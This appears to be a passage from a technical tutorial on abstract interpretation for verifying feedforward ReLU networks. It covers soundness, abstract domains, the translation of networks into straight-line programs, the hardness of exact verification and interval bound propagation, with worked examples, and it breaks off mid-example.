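# Abstract interpretation of neural networks as loop-free programs of affine and ReLU assignments

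## Background: what a sound analysis of a network promises

Abstract interpretation is a method for proving facts about a computer program without running it on every input. An analyser tracks sets of values through the program and ends with a set that contains every result the program could produce. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary software, but a trained neural network is also a program, and it is simple in that its arithmetic runs once, from the inputs to the outputs. Networks are difficult to analyse because they are large and because the proof should cover a huge number of inputs.

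### Networks and their properties

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which multiplies each of its inputs by a constant (a weight), adds up the products and another constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The networks considered here use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer. The layer computes an affine function W·x + b, where x is the vector of inputs, W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of biases, and then applies ReLU to each component of the result. In a feedforward network, the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, and no layer feeds back into an earlier one. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant.

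In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) work through a layer of two neurons with the input (2, 3, 1). One neuron has weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1. Its sum is 1·2 + 0·3 + 2·1 − 1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The other has weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0. Its sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The layer therefore returns (3, 0). In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

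One can prove that a program for computing factorials agrees with the mathematical definition. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that this cannot be done for a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat picture. One can still state narrower requirements, called properties. A property consists of an input region X and a set C of permitted outputs, and the network f has the property if f(x) lies in C for every x in X.

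Robustness, the property that researchers have studied most, requires that small changes to an input leave its classification unchanged. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits, and c is an image of a 7. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The input region could be the set of all images in which every pixel is within 0.1 of the same pixel in c, and C would then be the set of score vectors in which 7 has the highest score. This property is local because it is tied to one image. Albarghouthi gives an example of a global property, which is not tied to a particular input, for a network that steers an aircraft away from others: if the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500.

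A proof covers only the sets X and C. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust, though its accuracy is very low. Checking that the two sets express what a user cares about is a separate and often harder problem.

Testing can refute a robustness property by finding one misclassified image in X, but it cannot prove the property because X contains too many images to check. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, the darkest and the brightest that X allows, there would be 2^784 images, or about 10^236. A machine that checked 10^18 of them per second would need about 10^218 seconds. With realistic pixel values the count is far higher. Gehr and colleagues count more than 10^1154 variants of an image of an 8 in which each of 84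 bright pixels may become brighter and is stored as a 64-bit number.

Even if it were possible to test every combination of darkest and brightest pixel values, passing would not prove that a property holds across the input region, because a network can behave worst in the middle of it. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is a network with two ReLU neurons that computes the absolute value of x. On the interval from −1 to 1, its output is 1 at both ends and 0 in the centre, so the claim "the output is always above 0.5" passes the test at both ends even though it is false.

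### Sets in place of single inputs

The alternative is to apply the network to all of X at once. For a function f, the concrete transformer T_f maps a set of inputs to the set of their outputs:

T_f(X) = {f(x) : x in X}.

The property holds exactly when T_f(X) ⊆ C. This condition is hard to check directly because X is usually infinite and each ReLU can add another fold to its image. Abstract interpretation therefore replaces arbitrary sets with shapes that a computer can store in a few numbers.

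An abstract domain is a family of such shapes, and each shape in it is an abstract element. The simplest domain consists of boxes, which give each variable a lower and an upper bound. The abstraction function α maps a set of points to a shape that encloses it, and the concretization function γ maps a shape to the set of all points inside it. Therefore X ⊆ γ(α(X)) for every set X, and the analyser must also consider any points in γ(α(X)) that are not in X.

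An abstract transformer f# does to shapes what f does to points. It takes the shape before a computation and returns a shape for the situation after it. The one thing it must never do is lose a value that can really occur. A transformer is sound if, for every abstract element a,

T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

Applying f to any point in the shape gives a point in the new shape. Gehr and colleagues use this condition for neural networks, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) still states it in the same form.

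Soundness survives composition, which is why one can analyse a long program a statement at a time. Let f consist of f1 followed by f2, each with a sound transformer. Every value that f1 can produce from γ(a) lies in γ(f1#(a)). Every value that f2 can produce from there lies in γ(f2#(f1#(a))). So the composed transformer is sound too, however many steps there are. For a whole network the argument is a chain of three inclusions:

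T_f(X) ⊆ T_f(γ(α(X))) ⊆ γ(f#(α(X))) ⊆ C.

The first holds because α encloses X, and a larger set has a larger image. The second is soundness. The analyser has to check only the third, on the single shape that comes out at the end. If the check succeeds, the property holds for every input in X, including the ones that nobody will ever try. (The argument concerns real numbers. Computers round, and a careful analyser has to allow for that.)

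A small example from Gehr and colleagues shows how much the choice of shape matters. The inputs are four points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The function sends (x1, x2) to (y1, y2) with y1 = 2·x1 − x2 and y2 = x2, and the property to prove is y1 ≥ −2. It holds, since the four values of y1 are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The paper encloses the points in three ways:

- The box has the constraints 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3.
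- The zonotope, a centrally symmetric shape with parallel opposite sides, is here a hexagon. It consists of the points (1 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2, 2 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε3), where each ε ranges from −1 to 1. The shared term ε1 ties the two coordinates together.
- The polyhedron, a region bounded by arbitrary linear constraints, is x2 ≤ 2·x1 + 1, x2 ≤ 4 − x1, x2 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ x1. It is the smallest convex region around the four points.

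| Enclosure | Whole-number points inside | Range of y1 | Proves y1 ≥ −2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 to 2 | yes |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 to 2 | yes |
| Box | 9 | −3 to 3 | no |

The box is imprecise because it includes the corner (0, 3), where y1 = −3. A box records the ranges of x1 and x2 but not how they vary together, so it must allow the smallest x1 with the largest x2. The hexagon excludes that corner. Polyhedra are even more precise but require much more computation, which is the usual tradeoff in this field.

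Some of the loss can come from α itself. A finite set of points has a unique smallest box around it, but a set may have no best zonotope or polyhedron. Albarghouthi gives the example of a disc, where adding sides to the surrounding polygon can always make the fit tighter. In the robustness case, an input region that lets each pixel vary by 0.1 is already a box, so all the imprecision comes from the transformers.

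### Sound, exact and complete

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A transformer that always returns "any value" is sound but proves nothing of interest. A useful analysis must also be precise, and two further terms describe precision.

A transformer is exact if its result contains only values that can occur from the element it received, so the inclusion in the soundness condition becomes an equality. In the example, the zonotope transformer for the function is exact and the box transformer is not. The smallest box around the outputs includes the point (−3, 1), which no point of the input box produces. Getting y2 = 1 requires x2 = 1, and y1 = −3 then requires x1 = −1, which is outside the input box.

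A transformer is exact only relative to the abstract element it receives. The zonotope transformer adds no imprecision, but its lower bound for y1 is −2, while the true minimum is −1. The difference comes from the earlier step, where the hexagon enclosed points other than the four. An analysis with zonotopes would therefore fail to prove y1 ≥ −1.5, although this is also true.

A complete method proves every property that holds. For software in general, no method can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Patrick Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* explains that this is because of undecidability, meaning that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for all programs. Complete methods do exist for networks of affine functions and ReLUs. They translate the network and the property into constraints for a solver, which considers both branches of each ReLU where necessary. These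 methods can be slow. Singh and colleagues note that the robustness question for these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all instances, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise states that complete methods do not scale in the worst case. An analyser of ReLU networks that gives up completeness therefore does so for speed, not because undecidability forces it to, as it does for general software.

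When an incomplete analysis fails to prove a property, the property may be false, or the shapes may have been too coarse. If the property holds, the failure is a false alarm. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates this with a shopping bill of €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, which totals €14.20. Rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16. This estimate is sound because the true total can never exceed it, but a shopper with €15 would wrongly conclude that the money might not be enough. Rounding each price up to the next half euro gives exactly €15, which removes the false alarm.

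We seldom know the exact range of a network's outputs. Urban analyses a small network with six inputs between −1 and 1 and asks whether one output always exceeds the other. Boxes show that the difference of the two outputs lies between −6171.35 and 5000. The difference must be positive, but this range includes negative values, so the analyser raises an alarm. The lower bound means only that boxes could not rule out a negative difference, and it is not evidence that any input produces one.

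A counterexample, unlike an alarm, is an actual input in X whose output lies outside C. The corner (0, 3) is easy to mistake for one because the function sends it to y1 = −3, but it is not one of the four inputs. To turn an alarm into a refutation, one has to find a candidate input, confirm that it belongs to X, and run the network on it to check that the output lies outside C.

### From program analysis to networks

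Cousot and Cousot (1977) introduced the framework in *Abstract interpretation*, which showed that several apparently unrelated program analysis techniques were instances of one scheme. Part of their theory deals with computations that may run forever, such as loops. A feedforward network has no loops, so an analyser doesn't need this part and can go through the program once.

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) built on the Cousots' framework, using intervals as the abstract domain and defining α and γ explicitly. They believed their work was the first formal verification of a learned function of this sort, and the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the seminal contribution. Albarghouthi dates the first use of interval arithmetic in network verification later, to 2018.

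Their network had only three hidden neurons, with the logistic function (a smooth curve from 0 to 1) in place of the ReLU. It predicted one coordinate of the tip of a robot arm from six joint angles. In all 141 training examples, that coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. To check whether the predictions could leave a given range, the tool approximated the logistic curve by boxes of adjustable width and had a solver look for a violation. If the solver reported one, the tool ran the real network on the midpoint of the reported intervals. If the real network's output stayed within the range there, the tool treated the counterexample as spurious, narrowed the boxes and tried again.

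After 11 rounds and about six seconds, it proved that the predictions stay within ±0.575 metres. For ±0.55 metres it found a genuine violation. The network was good by the usual measure, with an estimated error of 0.024 metres on unseen examples, but for some joint angles its predictions were more than 20 centimetres outside the range of its training data. The experiment also gave an early indication of how much precision slows the solver. On one easy check, making the boxes a hundred times narrower raised the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

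In the following years much of the work relied on solvers. The solver in Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) took just over nine minutes to prove that a digit classifier would never mistake one image for a 4 under noise that left the border pixels fixed and differed only by a limited amount between neighbouring pixels.

Gehr and colleagues then returned to abstract interpretation with AI2, an analyser for networks with ReLUs. They rewrote each layer as affine functions with conditions, so that the analysis could use any abstract domain that supports a few standard operations. AI2 also handled convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights across an image, and proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons.

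## Writing a network as a loop-free program

An abstract interpreter processes program statements, so we first write the network as a list of them. A feedforward ReLU network needs only two kinds. An affine assignment sets a variable to a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier variables. A ReLU assignment sets a variable to the larger of zero and one earlier variable. Each hidden neuron becomes an affine assignment followed by a ReLU assignment, and each output neuron becomes a single affine assignment. The result is a loop-free, or straight-line, program in which every statement runs at most once, in a fixed order.

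### The example program

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) explains its analyser, DeepPoly, using a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. Its weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and its biases are all 0 except for a 1 at the first output. The inputs x1 and x2 represent two pixels, each with a value between −1 and 1. The table gives the program line by line, with the values from two sample runs.

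| Statement | Part of the network | Run from (1, 0.5) | Run from (−1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 ← x1 + x2 | first hidden layer, sum | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| x4 ← x1 − x2 | first hidden layer, sum | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| x5 ← max(0, x3) | first hidden layer, ReLU | 1.5 | 0 |
| x6 ← max(0, x4) | first hidden layer, ReLU | 0.5 | 0 |
| x7 ← x5 + x6 | second hidden layer, sum | 2 | 0 |
| x8 ← x5 − x6 | second hidden layer, sum | 1 | 0 |
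| x9 ← max(0, x7) | second hidden layer, ReLU | 2 | 0 |
| x10 ← max(0, x8) | second hidden layer, ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| x11 ← x9 + x10 + 1 | score of class 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x12 ← x10 | score of class 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network chooses class 1 when x11 is greater than x12, as it is in both runs. The property to prove is that it chooses class 1 for every input in the square.

The program assigns each variable exactly once, in increasing order of index, and a statement may use only variables with smaller indices than the one it assigns. x3 therefore has the same value wherever it appears, and a bound on x3 holds until the end of the program.

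This also works for networks that are not arranged in layers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines a feedforward ReLU network as a finite directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier node. The nodes of such a graph can always be ordered so that each comes after all its inputs, and writing the statements in that order gives a loop-free program.

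Urban does this for the six-input network described above, which helps decide whether an aircraft should land or go around. The network becomes a 20-line Python program. Six lines read the inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope), twelve compute the hidden neurons and two compute the outputs. Before analysing the program, she splits a line such as x10 = ReLU(...) into one that computes the sum and one that applies the ReLU.

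### Three notations

The list of single assignments is DeepPoly's notation. AI2 has a different one, in which a whole vector passes through a chain of functions. Gehr and colleagues call these functions conditional affine transformations and define them by a short grammar. A function can take three forms:

- an affine function, W·x + b
- a choice between functions, written "case E1: f1(x), ..., case Ek: fk(x)", which uses the first case whose condition holds
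- one function applied to the result of another, f(f′(x))

A condition E is a single comparison or several joined by "and". Each comparison sets one entry of the vector against zero (xi ≥ 0 or xi < 0) or against another entry (xi ≥ xj). A ReLU on entry i is a two-case statement:

ReLUi(x) = case (xi ≥ 0): x, case (xi < 0): I(i←0)·x

Here I(i←0) is the identity matrix with row i replaced by zeros, so multiplying by it sets entry i to 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged. Both cases are affine. A layer of n ReLUs is a chain of n such functions, one for each entry.

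In this notation the example program is

N(x) = V·R(W·R(W·x)) + b,

where R applies ReLU1 and then ReLU2, W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), V has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and b is (1, 0). The same W appears twice because the two hidden layers have the same weights. Each step overwrites the vector, so the values of x3 and x4 are gone once the first layer has finished. DeepPoly's list keeps them, which is useful for an analysis that relates late variables to early ones.

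The third notation comes from ordinary program analysis. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, build programs from assignments and tests with three operations. P1; P2 runs one program after another, P1 ⊕ P2 runs either of two programs, and P\* repeats a program any finite number of times. A test b? lets an execution continue only if b is true. The familiar "if b then P1 else P2" is shorthand for (b?; P1) ⊕ (¬b?; P2), a guarded choice, where ¬b means "not b". The statement for x5 becomes

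(x3 ≥ 0?; x5 := x3) ⊕ (x3 < 0?; x5 := 0).

This form also shows what a ReLU does to a set of values. Suppose x3 can be −1 or 2. The test on the left keeps only 2, and the assignment gives (x3, x5) = (2, 2). The test on the right keeps only −1, and the assignment gives (−1, 0). The choice returns the union, {(2, 2), (−1, 0)}.

All three notations describe the same function. DeepPoly's notation suits a domain with a special rule for the maximum with zero. With the other two, an analyser can handle a ReLU as AI2 does, using its existing operations for splitting a shape at a condition and merging the pieces.

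### Translating other layers

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Gehr and colleagues work through a 4 × 4 image and a 2 × 2 filter with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 2) and bias 1. The filter fits in nine positions, so the output is 3 × 3. If x1 to x16 are the pixels read row by row, the filter's first position covers x1, x2, x5 and x6, and gives

y1 ← x1 − x5 + 2·x6 + 1,

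followed by a ReLU. The next position covers x2, x3, x6 and x7 and uses the same weights. Together the nine sums are one affine function with a 9 × 16 matrix. It is sparse: only 27 of its 144 entries differ from zero. A convolution therefore needs no new kind of statement, and an analyser can save work by skipping the zeros.

Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each block. AI2 reorders the vector so that the values of each block are next to each other, then defines one case for each possible position of the maximum. For a 2 × 2 block with values 0, 1, 2 and −4, the third case applies, because its condition is x3 ≥ x1, x3 ≥ x2 and x3 ≥ x4. The affine function for that case keeps the 2 and deletes the other three values.

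One can also express a maximum with the two basic kinds of statement, since

max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a).

If b is larger, the ReLU adds the difference; otherwise it adds nothing. Applying the identity three times gives the maximum of four numbers. For the block above, the running maximum goes from 0 to 1, then to 2, and stays at 2.

This rewriting is correct for every input, but it can make an analysis less precise. Suppose a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so their maximum does too. An analyser that tracks only these ranges computes that b − a is between −1 and 1, that ReLU(b − a) is between 0 and 1, and that a + ReLU(b − a) is between 0 and 2. The upper bound doubles because the analyser treats the two occurrences of a as independent. DeepPoly avoids this loss by treating max pooling as a separate kind of statement with its own transformer. It has another kind for the smooth activation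 functions sigmoid and tanh, which no finite combination of affine and ReLU assignments can reproduce exactly.

Batch normalisation rescales the values in a network. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. Once training is over these numbers are constants, and the layer is affine. If z is its input, m the mean, d the square root of the variance (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and s and t the learned scale and shift, its output is s·(z − m)/d + t. Suppose the previous statement is z ← 2·x1 − x2 + 3, with m = 1, d = 2, s = 4 and t = 5. Substituting z gives the single statement

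y ← 4·x1 − 2·x2 + 9.

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents a tool that automates this step and prepares networks for 13 verifiers. The tool folds a batch normalisation layer into the convolution or matrix multiplication before it, or converts the layer into an equivalent convolution if there is none. Verifiers that do not support batch normalisation can then analyse the network.

A residual connection adds the output of one layer to a later result, skipping several layers in between. In a list of single assignments, this is an ordinary affine assignment that refers to an earlier variable, such as y ← x9 + x5. In AI2's notation, the vector has to include the earlier value until it is added. Singh and colleagues focus on layered networks but note that their methods apply unchanged to more general network shapes.

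### The property as one more statement

The example property compares two outputs, and knowing the exact range of each may not be enough to prove it. Over the whole square, x11 ranges from 1 to 5 and x12 from 0 to 2. From these ranges alone, x11 − x12 could be anything from −1 to 5. The value −1 would require x11 = 1 and x12 = 2 on the same input, which never happens.

Singh and colleagues therefore add the property to the program as another affine assignment:

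x13 ← x11 − x12.

The property holds exactly when x13 is always positive. In the two sample runs, x13 is 3 and 1. With r classes, the program needs r − 1 assignments like the one to x13, one for each class other than the one the network should output.

More complicated properties need more statements. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a clothing classifier that should score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever its answer is "coat". Their tool adds layers to the end of the network that classify its outputs as violations or non-violations. The property then becomes the claim that the extended network always gives the same answer, which a verifier that can prove only robustness can check.

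### Why sound transformers compose

Sound transformers compose, as explained above, so an analyser can take the statements one at a time. For a statement f followed by g, with sound transformers f# and g#, and any abstract element a, the argument in symbols is

T_g(T_f(γ(a))) ⊆ T_g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The first step uses the soundness of f#, and the second uses the soundness of g#. The example program has eleven statements, including the one for x13, so applying the argument ten times covers the whole program.

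The first step relies on T_g being monotone, meaning that adding inputs never removes outputs. Campion and colleagues point out that this holds for every program in their language. The proof doesn't require g# to be monotone, so an abstract transformer may return a smaller shape for a larger input shape, as long as each result contains every value that can occur. The transformers can also use different methods, so an analyser can apply a precise rule to one ReLU and a faster, less precise rule to the next.

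If both transformers are exact, both inclusions become equalities. Therefore, only a statement with an inexact transformer can add new false points. Gehr and colleagues note that zonotopes and polyhedra handle affine functions exactly. The input square is both a zonotope and a polyhedron, so with either domain, all the imprecision in the example program must come from its four ReLU assignments.

### What the absence of loops changes

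Most of the difficulty in analysing ordinary programs comes from loops. Campion and colleagues give the example of a loop that subtracts 1 from a positive number and adds 1 to any other number, and can run any number of times. One can find every value reachable from 3 by collecting the values round by round: {3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {0, 1, 2, 3}. The last set is a fixpoint, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged, because 0 leads back to 1.

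For a loop that keeps adding 1, the sets grow forever, so this procedure never stops. To make the analysis terminate, analysers use widening, which replaces a bound that keeps growing with a much weaker one, often infinity. This can discard a lot of information.

Analysing a feedforward network requires none of this, because its program never uses the repetition P\*. The analyser applies one transformer per statement and then stops, which takes eleven steps for the example program.

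A loop-free program can still have branches. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) describes how an analyser handles them. If the current shape rules out one branch, the analyser follows only the other. Otherwise, it analyses both and merges the results into one shape that contains them.

Merging the two branches of a ReLU can lose precision. In the example program, x3 ranges from −2 to 2. In the (x3, x5) plane, one branch of x5 ← max(0, x3) produces the segment from (−2, 0) to (0, 0), and the other produces the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra are all convex, which means that they contain the whole segment between any two of their points. No convex domain can represent this ReLU exactly, because any convex shape that contains (−2, 0) and (2, 2) also contains their midpoint (0,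 1), even though x5 is 0 when x3 is 0.

### Counting paths and finding the exact range

An analyser could avoid merging by following every path through the program separately. A path is one combination of branches, so four ReLU assignments give 2^4 = 16 paths. Along each path, every statement is affine.

Most of these paths never occur. The table lists the paths that cover a region of positive area. The diagonals divide the input square into four triangles, and the sign of x2 divides the right-hand triangle again. A ReLU is "on" if its input is at least 0 and "off" otherwise.

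| Region of the square | x5 | x6 | x9 | x10 | x13 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right triangle, upper half | on | on | on | on | 2·x1 + 1 | 0.5 |
| Right triangle, lower half | on | on | on | off | 2·x1 + 1 | 0.5 |
| Top triangle | on | off | on | on | x1 + x2 + 1 | 1 |
| Bottom triangle | off | on | on | off | x1 − x2 + 1 | 1 |
| Left triangle | off | off | on | on | 1 | 1 |

The areas add up to 4, the area of the square. A sixth path (off, on, on, on) occurs only on the line from the centre to the corner (−1, −1), where x4 is 0, and a line has no area. The other ten paths are impossible. Eight of them require x7 to be negative, but x7 is the sum of two ReLU outputs. The remaining two require x8 = x5 − x6 to be negative while x6 is 0.

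The exact range of x13 follows from the table. In the left triangle x13 is always 1, and in each of the other regions it rises from 1 at the centre of the square to 3 at a corner or along the right edge. The same result follows from the program itself:

x13 = x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1.

The term x10 cancels, and x9 equals x7 because x7 is never negative. The sum x5 + x6 is at least 0. It is at most 2 because it equals 2·x1 if both ReLUs are on, and x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0 otherwise. Since x13 changes continuously with the inputs, it takes every value between its minimum and maximum. Its exact range is [1, 3], and the property holds.

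Every sound analysis of this program must return a range that contains [1, 3]. The analysis proves the property if the lower bound of that range is above 0, so the bound can be almost 1 too low.

### Why exact analysis is hard

Following every path doesn't work for larger networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2^300, or about 10^90, paths. They gave eight simple questions about these networks to four general-purpose solvers, writing each ReLU as an if-then-else expression. Two of the solvers answered two questions each within four hours, and the other two answered none. Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight by postponing the choice of a branch until it seemed necessary.

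A cleverer solver can skip many paths, but probably not on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given set. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "not A, or B, or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

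y ← 1 − max(0, a − b + c − 1).

The result is 0 if a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 1 for the other seven. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause is true. A fast method for finding an input that produces the output n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the construction also has to rule out values such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original proof failed to do so. It required max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε, in order to force x close to 0 or 1. But x = 2ε gives the value 0, which passes the test, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. They repaired the proof with the expression

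max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Katz and colleagues used an input as the proposed solution, but did not show that such an input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used a path, which fixes the branch of every ReLU. Only linear equations and inequalities then remain, and known algorithms solve these in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing the branches, and the problem is easy for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

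NP-completeness applies to the search for a violation. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, in the class coNP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that contains a small ball. Making the region smaller therefore doesn't remove the worst cases.

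Having few inputs limits the number of regions. Since n straight lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten ReLUs has at most 56 regions, far fewer than its 1,024 combinations of branches. However, the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method in how it scales with the number of inputs.

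Soltanalian examines mathematically whether hard networks depend on perfectly chosen weights, by adding a small random error to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact method runs in expected polynomial time on every network disturbed in this way. The result concerns the worst network an adversary could choose before the errors are added, so it doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard.

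### Where loops return

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step and its previous state as an additional input. If the sequence length is fixed, one can unroll the network into a loop-free program by writing out the statements once for each step, with new variable names. Ten steps give a program ten times as long as a single step. A proof for this program covers only sequences of length ten, so proving a claim about sequences of every length requires analyzing the loop itself.

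Some networks have a loop even for a single input. The monDEQ, a type of network that Müller and colleagues analyse, repeats the step s ← g(x, s) until the state s stops changing, and computes its output from the final state. In their example, s has two components and starts at (0, 0). With the input (0.2, 0.5), it moves to (0.07, 0.03), then to (0.102, 0.052), and eventually settles near (0.1231, 0.0846). The output is the first component minus the second, about 0.0385, and a positive output means class 1.

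The standard treatment of loops works badly here because it combines the states from every round, while the output depends only on the last. Müller and colleagues let each input vary by 0.05 and applied this treatment with zonotopes. The output range they got included 0, so the analysis could not prove that the network always chooses class 1, although it does.

Their own method relies on a monDEQ converging to the same final state wherever it starts. They apply the abstract transformer of g repeatedly, without merging the rounds, until the new shape lies inside the previous one. A run that starts inside the previous shape then never leaves it, so the final state must also be inside. In the example, the resulting output range is entirely positive, which proves the property. The argument depends on guaranteed convergence, which loops in ordinary programs usually lack.

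## Intervals: one lower and one upper bound for each variable

Interval analysis uses boxes, which store a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each variable. Researchers who apply it to neural networks usually call it interval bound propagation (IBP). It needs one abstract transformer for affine assignments and another for ReLU assignments.

### The two transformers

An affine assignment has the form y ← b + w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn. To make y as small as possible, take every variable with a positive weight at its lower bound and every variable with a negative weight at its upper bound:

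l_y = b + (sum of wi·li over the positive weights) + (sum of wi·ui over the negative weights).

Swapping l and u on the right-hand side gives the upper bound. For example, let y ← 4·x1 − 2·x2 + 9, with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 3]. The lower bound of y is 9 + 4·0 − 2·3 = 3, and the upper bound is 9 + 4·1 − 2·(−1) = 15.

An equivalent form, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) use in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describes each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. A whole layer then has

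centre W·c + b and radius |W|·r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. In the example, the centres are 0.5 and 1 and the radii are 0.5 and 2. The new centre is 4·0.5 − 2·1 + 9 = 9 and the new radius is 4·0.5 + 2·2 = 6, which again gives [3, 15]. This form takes two matrix multiplications per layer, where an ordinary run takes one. It also shows that the radius depends only on the sizes of the weights and not on their signs.

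A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The interval stays the same if l is at least 0 and becomes [0, 0] if u is at most 0. If the ReLU is unstable, with l < 0 < u, the result is [0, u]. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, handle every activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid, in the same way, by applying it to the two bounds.

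Both transformers return the smallest sound interval for the variable they assign. In the affine example, y is 3 at (0, 3) and 15 at (1, −1), and it takes every value in between because it changes continuously. A ReLU's output reaches its lower bound when its input is l and its upper bound when its input is u.

The transformers are still not exact, because even the tightest box can contain combinations of values that never occur. In the example program, the box for x3 and x4 is a square that includes the point (2, 2), which would require x1 = 2. The pairs (x3, x4) that can occur fill a diamond with half the area of the square.

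### Running the example program

The table gives the result of each statement for inputs between −1 and 1, next to the true range.

| Variable | Interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
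| x13 | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The lower bound of x13 is −1, so the proof fails. Since the property holds, this is a false alarm.

x13 = −1 would require x11 = 1 and x12 = 2 on the same input. This is impossible because x11 is x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 is x10, so x10 would have to be both 0 and 2. A box does not record that x11 and x12 both depend on x10, so the analyser subtracts their intervals as if the variables were unrelated.

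*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates the dependency problem of interval arithmetic with x − x for x in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

Simplifying the last three statements to x13 ← x9 + 1, which cancels x10, gives x13 the interval [1, 5], and the proof succeeds. The upper bound is still 2 too high because the analysis loses precision earlier, at x7 ← x5 + x6. There it adds the maxima of x5 and x6, although x5 is 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and x6 is 2 only at (1, −1). No similar cancellation is available at that statement, because ReLUs lie between the shared inputs and x5 and x6.

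The result of an interval analysis therefore depends on how one writes a function, not only on which function it is. Consider the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

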